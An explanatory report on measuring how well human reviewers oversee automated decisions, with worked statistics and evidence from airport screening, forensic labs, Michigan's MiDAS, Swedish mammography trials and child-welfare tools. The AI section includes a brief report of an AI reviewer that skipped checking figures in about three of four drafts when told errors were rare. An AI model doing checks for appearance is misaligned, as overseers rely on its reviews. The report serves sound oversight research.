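| Later outcomes | What happened to the person afterwards | Errors that everyone missed at the time | Slow, and often unknown after a refusal |
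| Reversals on appeal | Adverse decisions that people challenged | A minimum for wrongful adverse decisions | Few people appeal |

### Planted cases

One planted case might copy Oakes's claim under another name, with a proposed refusal and a payslip that explains the extra £550. The panel passes if it objects to the refusal. The office must also plant some correct refusals, because otherwise a panel that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

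Suppose the panel catches all 60 planted errors. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%, but it cannot rule out 4%. When the panel catches every planted error, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number planted, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300. Telling office A from office B is much easier, since their reviewers would catch about 36 and 18 of the 60, respectively, but planting 60 errors at two a week would still take 30 weeks.

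People search differently in a test, so testing the panel in a single afternoon may not show how well it does in routine work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%, and all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work. The rarity of cancer in routine work probably explains much of the difference, although a test session differs from the clinic in other ways.

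An AI reviewer may also search less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a model that could look up figures to check drafts about companies' accounts. When its prompt gave an error rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three out of four cases.

The score also depends on which errors the office plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI systems generally caught more of the blatant errors in scientific papers than of the subtle ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A benefit office should therefore plant some files with a missing payslip and others with a wrong figure.

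The Houston Forensic Science Center shows that planting test cases can work on a large scale. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invent suspects, prepare evidence such as blood with a known alcohol level, and submit it through the police property room. They aim to make planted cases 5% of monthly casework. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 planted cases, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. The clues included neat handwriting and a gun that "smelled familiar" to one examiner.

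The perfect score is less reassuring because the laboratory counted some fingerprint cases as satisfactory if the analyst used the right technique, even if no print appeared. In one planted drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed that the box for fingerprint work was ticked. The case still counted as a pass, although it exposed a failure of two-person checking and led the laboratory to add a third check. Hundl and colleagues estimate that the programme needs at least two full-time staff.

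### Threat image projection at airports

The best-established form of planted cases is threat image projection, which airports use. While a screener examines an X-ray image of a passenger's bag, software sometimes adds a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. If not, staff inspect the bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, put the usual rate at 1% to 4% of bags. The principle is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 remark about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

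Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 100 images per screener when average detection was below 90%. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

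The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189. Average scores had risen, which left less room for screeners' scores to differ. The screeners may have improved or may have learned to recognise the images. Airports can limit this problem by replacing images that are too easy.

The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored well on projected images were more likely to find these items, which is good evidence that the method measures a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones, so a score of 90% on projected images does not mean that a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

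One reason may be that some projected images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images and found visual flaws or implausible scenes in 34% of them. A screener could raise their score by looking for such flaws instead of weapons. The airport's scores also covered only hits and misses on projected threats, not false alarms.

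At two planted cases a week, Oakes's office would need about two years to collect 200 results. It could use a smaller number to judge the panel as a whole, but not to rank its members. Cymek found that individual feedback can reduce social loafing, but a few planted cases are not enough evidence for a decision about someone's job.

### Re-reading the agreements

Office B's extra errors are among its agreements, so an auditor can look for them by taking a random sample of agreements and deciding each case again without seeing the earlier opinions. In a sample of 200 from each office, we would expect about four wrong agreements in office A and 15 in office B.

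*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar audit for AI judges, models that grade the output of other AI systems, such as notes of medical appointments. It recommends including a random sample of agreements, because both sides may have made the same mistake. It also recommends hiding the judge's verdict from the auditors, citing Dratsch's mammogram experiment.

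Hiding the first opinion from the second reviewer can reveal disagreements that an ordinary check might miss. In Houston, a second firearms examiner normally sees the first one's notes. When the laboratory hid the notes in 40 cases, the examiners initially disagreed in eight, and they settled all eight through discussion.

Auditors also miss errors, which can make a weak review look strong. Many American laboratories re-check cervical smears that they have passed as normal. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most report that their screening finds well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure at about 80%. The re-check found only 30% of smears with any abnormality and none at stricter thresholds.

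An auditor who found only 30% of the errors would discover 21 of the 70 hidden in office B's agreements. The office would then calculate that its reviewers had caught 30 of 51 known errors, or 59%, close to office A's true rate of 60%. The office can detect this problem by planting known errors in the audit sample too. *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, reports that at least two laboratories tested their re-checks this way.

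Experts sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinical annotators independently assessed the same 50 decisions in which an automated judge had found errors by medical AI systems. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An office should have at least two auditors read some of the same cases, and treat the audit's error rate as uncertain if the auditors often disagree.

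Organisations can also report the wrong percentage. An appendix from the CDC, the US public health agency, reports that published false-negative rates for cervical smears ranged from under 1% to 93%, partly because some studies gave the share of passed smears that turned out to be abnormal instead of the share of abnormal smears that the laboratory had missed. In office B, 7.4% of agreements are wrong, but the reviewers miss 70% of the errors. A manager who reported 7.4% as the miss rate would understate it nearly tenfold.

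### Cases that skipped the panel

The office needs to check a random sample of claims that were not routed to the panel, including both automatic payments and high-scoring refusals. Planted cases and re-reading the agreements would not find a wrongful refusal that skipped the panel because it scored 85.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of errors in US food benefits to compare reviewing only AI-flagged cases with a combined approach that adds ordinary review of unflagged cases. Even if the AI system found every error of the types it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 under the combined approach. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but reviewing unflagged cases is valuable because a system that gets better at detecting familiar errors will still miss the types it cannot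 recognise.

The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. This finds more errors, but the office has to adjust for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate. If it checks 20% of high-risk claims and 2% of the rest, each error found in the high-risk sample represents five claims and each error found in the other sample represents 50. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose reporting the random and high-risk samples separately.

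### Later outcomes and appeals

Later events can expose mistakes that the reviewer and the auditor both missed. A tax return may show that a claimant had a second job, or a woman with a clear mammogram may develop cancer. But if the office refuses Oakes's claim and he gives up, it may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

Knowing the outcome can also make an earlier mistake look more obvious than it was. *In-depth Retrospective Review of Originally Negative Screening Mammograms* examined earlier mammograms from women who later had confirmed breast cancer. Reviewers labelled 19% as showing clearly visible tumours, but only 12% when they read the images without clinical information. They were also reading an unusually high proportion of difficult cases, which probably made them more alert. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023), an audit of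 Polish cervical screening, reduced this problem by mixing in two other slides for each one that had preceded a cancer.

If the appeal decisions are correct, the share of denials reversed on appeal is a minimum for the share that were wrong. In the inspector general's figures for Medicare Advantage, the 21 reversals per 120 denials would mean that at least 17.5% of the denials were wrong. Because most patients did not appeal, the true share could in principle be as high as 99%. An insurer could also reduce reversals by making appeals harder, without making better decisions.

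### Review times, reviewers, backlogs and reasons

The office can use records of how the panel works to decide where to look for problems, but not to measure how many errors the panel catches. A three-minute review is suspicious if reading the file properly takes 40 minutes. But quick reviews are not always careless, and some quick reviews in the Aberdeen study found cancers. The office should compare review times for similar claims and check whether difficult files take longer.

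Some fields limit the pace of review. *Informatics applied to cytology* describes a US limit of 100 slides in eight hours for staff who screen cervical smears, or one every 4.8 minutes on average. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) quotes an EU rule that normally limits baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Such limits prevent the most obvious overload, but a reviewer can still work carelessly at a permitted pace.

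Differences in override rates are meaningful only if reviewers receive similar cases, preferably assigned at random, and enough of them. Suppose ten equally good reviewers each handle 100 cases and override 5% on average. By chance alone, one might override two cases and another eight or nine. If a much larger gap persists between two reviewers, the office should give both the same cases, because the one with more overrides may be catching more errors or reversing more correct results.

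A growing backlog shows that the panel has too little time for its workload, and claimants may suffer from the delay. A shrinking backlog is an improvement only if the catch rate does not fall. The office should also count the cases in which the default outcome applied because the panel did not answer in time.

The panel's reasons for overrides are the most useful for improving the system. If ten panel decisions in a month mention holiday pay, the developer probably needs to change how the score treats it. The office can look for mistakes in the cases where the panel agreed by reading its short reasons for agreeing.

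A gradual decline is easy to miss in monthly figures. Suppose auditors normally disagree with the panel in two of 50 cases a month. Four disagreements in one month could easily be chance, but four every month would be a concern. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up departures from the expected level. If the office allows one disagreement above the usual two, each month with four adds one point to the total, and months with fewer than three bring it back towards zero. When the total crosses a set limit, the office investigates whether the panel, the system or the mix of claims has changed.

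### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose office B's manager worries about the 95% concurrence rate and orders the reviewers to double their overrides. If they choose the extra 49 cases at random from those where they had agreed, they will correct about four errors and reverse about 45 correct results. Final errors will rise from 89 to about 131, even though the lower concurrence rate makes the reviewers look more independent.

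Pressure to accept automated decisions also does harm. The EDPS describes a profiling system that Poland's employment services used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support job seekers received. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued supposed welfare overpayments, performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

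Targets for the other measures can go wrong in similar ways. A minimum review time encourages people to leave files open. A backlog target encourages quick agreement, and so does requiring reasons only for overrides. Houston's laboratory gave analysts a gift card for correctly identifying a planted case and fined them a dollar for a wrong guess. This helped the laboratory make better planted cases, but it also made analysts unusually aware of the programme.

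The office can distort its measurements by using them to change the system. If it keeps whichever version of the software the panel agrees with most, it will favour versions whose errors the panel overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe this danger when AI models act as judges. In one study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. They recommend testing each change on cases not used in development, with assessors who cannot see the judge's scores.

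### Current recommendations and their basis

In 2025 the EDPS called for standard ways to measure human oversight. In its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, it asks organisations to set indicators such as the error detection rate and override frequency. The checklist also covers log samples, planted anomalies, response times and workload limits. The evidence for these recommendations, and for those of Abou Mrad and colleagues, varies.

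| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Plant anomalies and record the responses | Good evidence from baggage screening that the scores predict performance on real items, but little from benefit decisions |
| Hide the earlier verdict from auditors | Experiments showing that wrong advice misleads reviewers |
| Review random agreements and unflagged cases | Sound statistical reasoning, provided the auditors are accurate |
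| Audit a fixed share of logs, for example 10% | Judgement |
| Set workload quotas and "cool-down" periods | Judgement about sensible working conditions; the checklist gives no figures |
| Use cumulative-sum charts for disagreements with an AI judge | An established method for surgical results, but an untested proposal for this use |

The precision of a sample depends mainly on the number of cases in it, not the percentage sampled. A 10% sample would contain five files in an office with 50 agreements, too few to tell office A from office B, and 5,000 in an office with 50,000, probably more than the auditors need. An office should decide what difference it wants to detect before choosing the sample size.

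The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance, and sets no acceptable error detection rate. Abou Mrad and colleagues likewise describe their detailed requirements as proposals whose feasibility and benefits need testing. Oakes's office would have to choose its own standard, considering how much harm each missed error does.

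## How the design compares with full automation and with people alone

Even a panel that performs well may not be worth having. Oakes's office could instead let the system decide every claim, or have people decide every claim from the documents without seeing a score.

### Three arrangements and 10,000 cases

Suppose the system makes the wrong recommendation in 500 of 10,000 cases. The routing rule sends a fifth of the cases to the second body, and these 2,000 contain 300 of the errors. The second body corrects 70% of them, or 210, and wrongly reverses 3% of the 1,700 correct recommendations, or 51. The errors left at the end are

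200 never routed + 90 missed + 51 newly made = 341.

Full automation would leave all 500 errors. The second body reduces the total by 159, but 200 of the remaining errors never reach it. Better routing could help more than better reviewing. If the same 2,000 reviews covered 400 of the errors, 268 would remain. If the second body caught 90% of the 300 errors it sees now, 281 would remain.

Full automation is more accurate only if the second body makes more errors than it corrects. If the second body still catches 70% of the errors, it would have to reverse more than 12.4% of the correct recommendations (210 of 1,700) for full automation to be more accurate. If it still reverses 3% of the correct ones, it would have to catch fewer than 17% of the errors (51 of 300). A panel that simply follows the score would catch few errors and reverse few correct recommendations, so it would mostly waste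 time.

Full automation can also be cheaper overall while leaving more errors. At the costs used earlier for routing, 2,000 reviews cost 80,000. If every routed case is a proposed refusal, the second body prevents 210 wrongful refusals at 1,000 each and lets through 51 misstated claims at 400 each. That is a net gain of 189,600 before the cost of review, so the reviews are worth paying for. If every routed case is a proposed payment, the second body, with the same accuracy, prevents 210 wrongful payments but causes 51 wrongful refusals. The net gain is then 33,000, which is less than the reviews cost.

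People deciding alone would have to read all 10,000 files, five times the review work. They would leave fewer errors than the second body if they were wrong in fewer than 3.4% of cases, which may be hard to achieve. If they had the second body's error rates, 30% in the cases that the system gets wrong and 3% in the rest, they would make 435 errors, about two-thirds of them in the 9,500 cases that the system gets right. People who never see a score are free of automation bias, so they might do better on the system's 500 errors, but they would lose its help with the other cases.

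| Arrangement | Human reviews | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 500 |
| Second body reviews a fifth of cases | 2,000 | 341 |
| People alone, with the second body's error rates | 10,000 | 435 |
| People alone, wrong in 2% of cases | 10,000 | 200 |

More accurate people may still cost too much. People who were wrong in only 2% of cases would avoid 141 of the 341 errors. But the 8,000 additional reviews would cost 320,000, or about 2,270 for each error avoided, which is more than twice the assumed cost of a wrongful refusal. Even people who never made a mistake would cost about 940 for each error avoided.

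The ranking changes if the system is bad. Suppose it errs in 2,000 cases instead of 500, and the routed fifth contains 1,200 of these errors. Review by the second body would leave 1,184 errors, while people alone, with the same error rates as before, would make 840. The second body would never review the cases containing the other 800 system errors, and an office with such a system should probably stop using it.

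### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan used a much worse system from October 2013 to August 2015. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on a program called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits, decide whether they were guilty and collect the penalties. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked.

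MiDAS compared claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. If an employer did not say which weeks a person had worked, the program spread the pay evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $2,600 in the first two weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $200 every week, including the weeks when they were properly claiming benefits.

The program then sent the person a questionnaire. Failing to answer within 10 or 14 days counted as fraud, even if the questionnaire had gone to an old address or an online account that the person no longer checked. Choosing "I needed the money" also counted, even if the person denied deliberately giving false information. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

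The agency later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program resolved the case | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program opened the case, then referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

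The higher error rate that people often quote, 93%, came from an earlier review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, but it does not show how much. Every case in the review had ended in a fraud finding, so the figures exclude anyone an investigator had cleared. The 44% is the share of the investigators' fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of the program's errors that they missed.

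Investigators could have produced this figure by catching most of the wrong accusations or only a minority of them, depending on which cases the agency referred. Suppose they upheld every correct accusation. If 85 of every 100 accusations referred to them were wrong, as in the automated cases, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 people wrongly accused to end with 44% wrong. But if the agency referred stronger cases, of which only 50 in 100 were wrong, they would have had to clear only about 11 of the 50.

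The court record also makes the comparison less clear. Staff could make fraud decisions themselves, but they could use the same decision trees as the program. The agency estimated that about 14.8% of the findings potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication", as claimants in an earlier lawsuit used the term, but it later listed 64% as resolved by computer. The examiners also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to answer the questionnaire, which raised the reversal rate wherever such findings were common.

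The reasons for the reversals show that an extra person can add little when everyone follows the same bad rule. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged the person's wages over the quarter. An investigator who accepted that method would have reached the same result as the program, however carefully they read the file. In another 15%, the agency obtained new information by contacting the claimant, which an investigator might have done at the start.

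Michigan had partly wanted the program to be stricter than its staff. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* recounts that a contractor recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties too harsh. That reluctance may have protected some honest claimants. The court also recounts that the agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015, and that federal officials told it an automated system may not make such decisions.

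MiDAS is a strong warning against automating fraud accusations with crude rules and poor notice, but it provides only weak evidence about second-body review, because the investigators were first reviewers and the agency did not choose their cases at random.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Random assignment makes the evidence from breast screening much stronger. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

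The score therefore worked as a routing rule for the second reader. Transpara's developers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of women would get each score, but only 3,800 of the 53,043 women in the AI group, or 7.2%, scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that this top group had contained 87–90% of the cancers found at screening in earlier studies of the same version. A rule that captures so many of the true cases keeps a far smaller share of them from the second reader than the rule in the calculation, which missed 40% of the errors.

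Radiologists in the AI group could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the mammogram unaided and then turned on marks around suspicious areas. In both groups, a second reader could see the first reader's assessment, and readers could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

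| | With AI, one or two readers | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
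| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The count of readings includes those at consensus meetings, which hardly increased. But when Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with AI in London, arbitrations rose sharply. One likely reason is that the London system's flag counted as a separate opinion, so a panel had to settle any disagreement, while a Swedish radiologist could dismiss a mark before it led to one.

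The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 12% lower in the AI group. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result met the trial's non-inferiority standard, which allowed up to 20% more.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues report that the additional cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening did not find more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are especially likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

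MASAI shows that a programme can safely drop most second readings if AI supports the remaining reader. It does not show that the second readings were useless, because in the AI group the trial both cut second readings and gave radiologists scores and marks to help them. If two readers with the same AI support had read every mammogram, they might have found still more cancers. The readers were also experienced radiologists at a single Swedish unit, using one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and a service with newer staff might do worse.

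The trial did not test full automation either. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have brought back 3,800 women, more than three times as many as the radiologists recalled. The researchers had told the radiologists to recall the 655 women with the highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of this group. The ScreenTrustCAD study came closer to automation, with AI alone performing about as well as two radiologists. But radiologists still discussed the flagged cases before recalling anyone, so the AI replaced the ordinary readers but did not make the final decision.

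### Allegheny County's high-risk default

Child-protection staff work with less certain evidence than radiologists. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report that a child may be in danger. A tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20 based on past records. If the score is high enough, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can override it.

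The supervisor's power is therefore the reverse of concurrence on an adverse decision. A high-scoring family is investigated unless a second person agrees to stop it. This protects children whom a hotline worker might overlook, but a family that the tool wrongly scores as high-risk depends on two people noticing the error.

Staff agreed with the high-risk default 61% of the time between 2016 and 2018, so they were not following it automatically. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. It compared the corrected scores with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

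This is encouraging because nobody had told the staff which scores were wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, which gave them evidence to question a score. But a corrected score is only a better prediction, and it cannot show whether investigating a particular family was the right decision.

A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), compared the decisions of staff in Allegheny County with those the algorithm alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points, and would have been 20 under the algorithm alone. The smaller gap does not prove that the staff's decisions were more accurate. Two other evaluations, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) and Rittenhouse and colleagues (2024), also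 found smaller racial disparities in interventions after the tool's introduction, but less clear effects on children's welfare. Both relied largely on before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the county could have affected the results.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) avoided that problem by running a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. It covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers, led by at least one supervisor, discussed each report and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would go into foster care within two years. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

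Children in families with an available score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just meets the standard (p = 0.046). The tool therefore probably reduced harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

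The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among the reports, not by investigating more families. They investigated about 30% of families with or without the score, and teams with access to it did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, and 6% when it did not. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm later when the team had the score, which suggests that those teams passed over fewer children in danger.

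Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, leaving the team more time for the new allegation. Notes from the meetings support this. Teams with the score more often mentioned who had custody, other children in the home and whether a problem was new. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

The trial did not have an algorithm-only group, because state law requires investigations in some cases whatever the family's history. To estimate what full automation would have done, Grimon and Mills simulated an algorithm that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They had to guess the results whenever it disagreed with the teams:

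- If the team investigated a child and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm.
- If the algorithm would have investigated a child and the team did not, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

Even with this advantage, the algorithm did not clearly beat the teams that had the score. When the simulation assumed realistic benefits from an investigation, the teams did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. This supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The algorithm also never saw the new allegation. An AI system that could read the caller's account might perform better, and this simulation cannot show whether it would beat the teams.

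Grimon and Mills also asked whether a default like Allegheny County's would have helped. When teams couldn't see the score, they left uninvestigated some children with the top score of 20 who later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. When teams could see it, later harm among such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above the mean. Compulsory investigation of these children might therefore have helped when teams had no score, but it would probably have added little once they could see it.

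The members of the Colorado team heard the same report, saw the score together and made one joint decision. Nobody reviewed a decision that somebody else had already made, so the team was not a second body in the sense used for Oakes's panel. The unanimity rule gave each member a power similar to concurrence, but it applied with and without the score. The trial therefore measured the value of giving a team a score and did not test adding a team to an automated decision. Fairness seemed to improve more with larger teams on some measures, but the county did not assign team sizes at random.

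### When people and AI do worse together

The results from Sweden and Colorado are better than those of most experiments on people working with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

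Combining people with an AI system tended to improve on both when the people were more accurate, but tended to give worse results than the system alone when the system was more accurate. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed more promise.

The 10,000 cases show how this can happen. In the 8,000 that skip the second body, the system is wrong only 2.5% of the time. If the second body reviewed these cases too, with the same accuracy as before, it would correct 140 errors but make 234 new ones, raising the total from 341 to 435. In the routed cases, where the system is wrong 15% of the time, the second body corrects many more errors than it makes. Selective routing can therefore avoid some of the losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments, provided that the score separates easy cases from hard ones.

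People also need information that the system lacks. In Colorado, the teams knew about the new allegation, which the algorithm did not take into account. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving some information only to the workers may have helped them, because they knew what the score left out. In Oakes's office, the payslips could serve the same purpose. If the system could read the payslips as well as the panel can, the panel would have less to add, and its wrongful reversals might outweigh its corrections.

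More recent experiments give mixed results. On one task, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were slightly more accurate with three AI advisers than the advisers were alone, but extra advisers did not help on every task. AI systems have also become much more accurate since most of the experiments in the meta-analysis. If the same pattern holds, unrestricted human overrides will do harm in a growing number of tasks. This is a reason to measure override accuracy regularly, since a panel that improved decisions at first may later make them worse.

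An office may have good reason not to automate a decision even when the AI system is more accurate on average. A review that slightly increases the total number of errors could still be worthwhile if it prevents enough of the most harmful ones.

### Delay, cost, consistency and fairness

Automated decisions are fast, but correcting a wrong one can take months or years. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was accusing him of fraud and demanding $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still seized his tax refund the following June. It cancelled the accusation at the end of September 2015, almost ten months after making it. The legal dispute lasted much longer. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System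 Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants.

Reviewing decisions before they take effect delays everyone whose case is routed, including people the system has treated correctly. Oakes's panel can read 50 files a week, so it would take 40 weeks to review the 2,000 routed cases and nearly four years to decide all 10,000. An office that abandoned the system would need five such panels to decide every case in 40 weeks. With only one panel, honest claimants could lose their homes while waiting for a decision.

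The savings from automation are easy to overstate because they appear immediately, while the cost of errors comes later. Michigan was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, before the settlement. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over its first two years and $15,000 a year after that, but the county kept paying for the teams. In Sweden, the AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings. At 30 to 60 seconds each, the average range at the Aberdeen screening centre, that would save radiologists roughly 400 to 800 hours. A service would have to weigh that saving against the cost of the AI system.

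Full automation is the most consistent arrangement if consistency means giving the same answer to the same data. MiDAS consistently averaged people's wages, and so repeated the same mistake thousands of times. People deciding alone vary more, but one officer's mistake need not affect everyone. A second body can even out differences between first reviewers if it sees cases from all of them. It also creates an inconsistency at the edge of the routing band. Two claimants in the same position may score 80 and 81, and in Oakes's office only the one who scored 80 would get a panel review before a refusal.

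Neither people nor algorithms are always fairer, because fairness depends on which mistakes each makes. When the Colorado teams could not see the risk scores, they investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores. With the scores visible, the rates were much closer. The simulated algorithm would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no apparent further reduction in harm. People and the algorithm therefore seem to have offset some of each other's biases. The evidence on race is fragile, however, because the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. In Sweden, the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether AI support affected racial or ethnic groups differently.

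A routing rule can add unfairness of its own. If scores are less accurate for people with irregular pay, more of them may wrongly score above 80 and lose the panel's protection. Full automation would expose them to the same mistakes, but claimants with regular pay would also have no panel. An office should therefore compare errors across groups for the whole process, including the cases that skipped the panel.

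### What the studies did not compare

None of these studies randomly assigned similar cases to all three arrangements: full automation, people alone, and an automated system with a separate second body. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments include people alone and AI alone, but they do not show what a separate body with the power to block a decision would add.

| Evidence | What it compares | What is missing |
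|---|---|---|
| Michigan's review | Automated findings and findings with an investigator | Random assignment, people without the program, a separate second body |
| MASAI | AI with one or two readers, and two readers without AI | AI deciding alone, AI support with two readers for everyone |
| Allegheny County | Staff decisions and algorithm scores | Random assignment, decisions without the supervisor's approval rule |
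| Colorado trial | Teams with and without a score | A real algorithm-only group, a separate second body |

None of them includes the second body's power to block a refusal. A trial could send similar proposed refusals to equally skilled panels and randomly assign each panel either to advise only or to have the power to block the refusal. That would show whether requiring concurrence prevents more wrongful refusals than advice does, and how many misstated claims it lets through.

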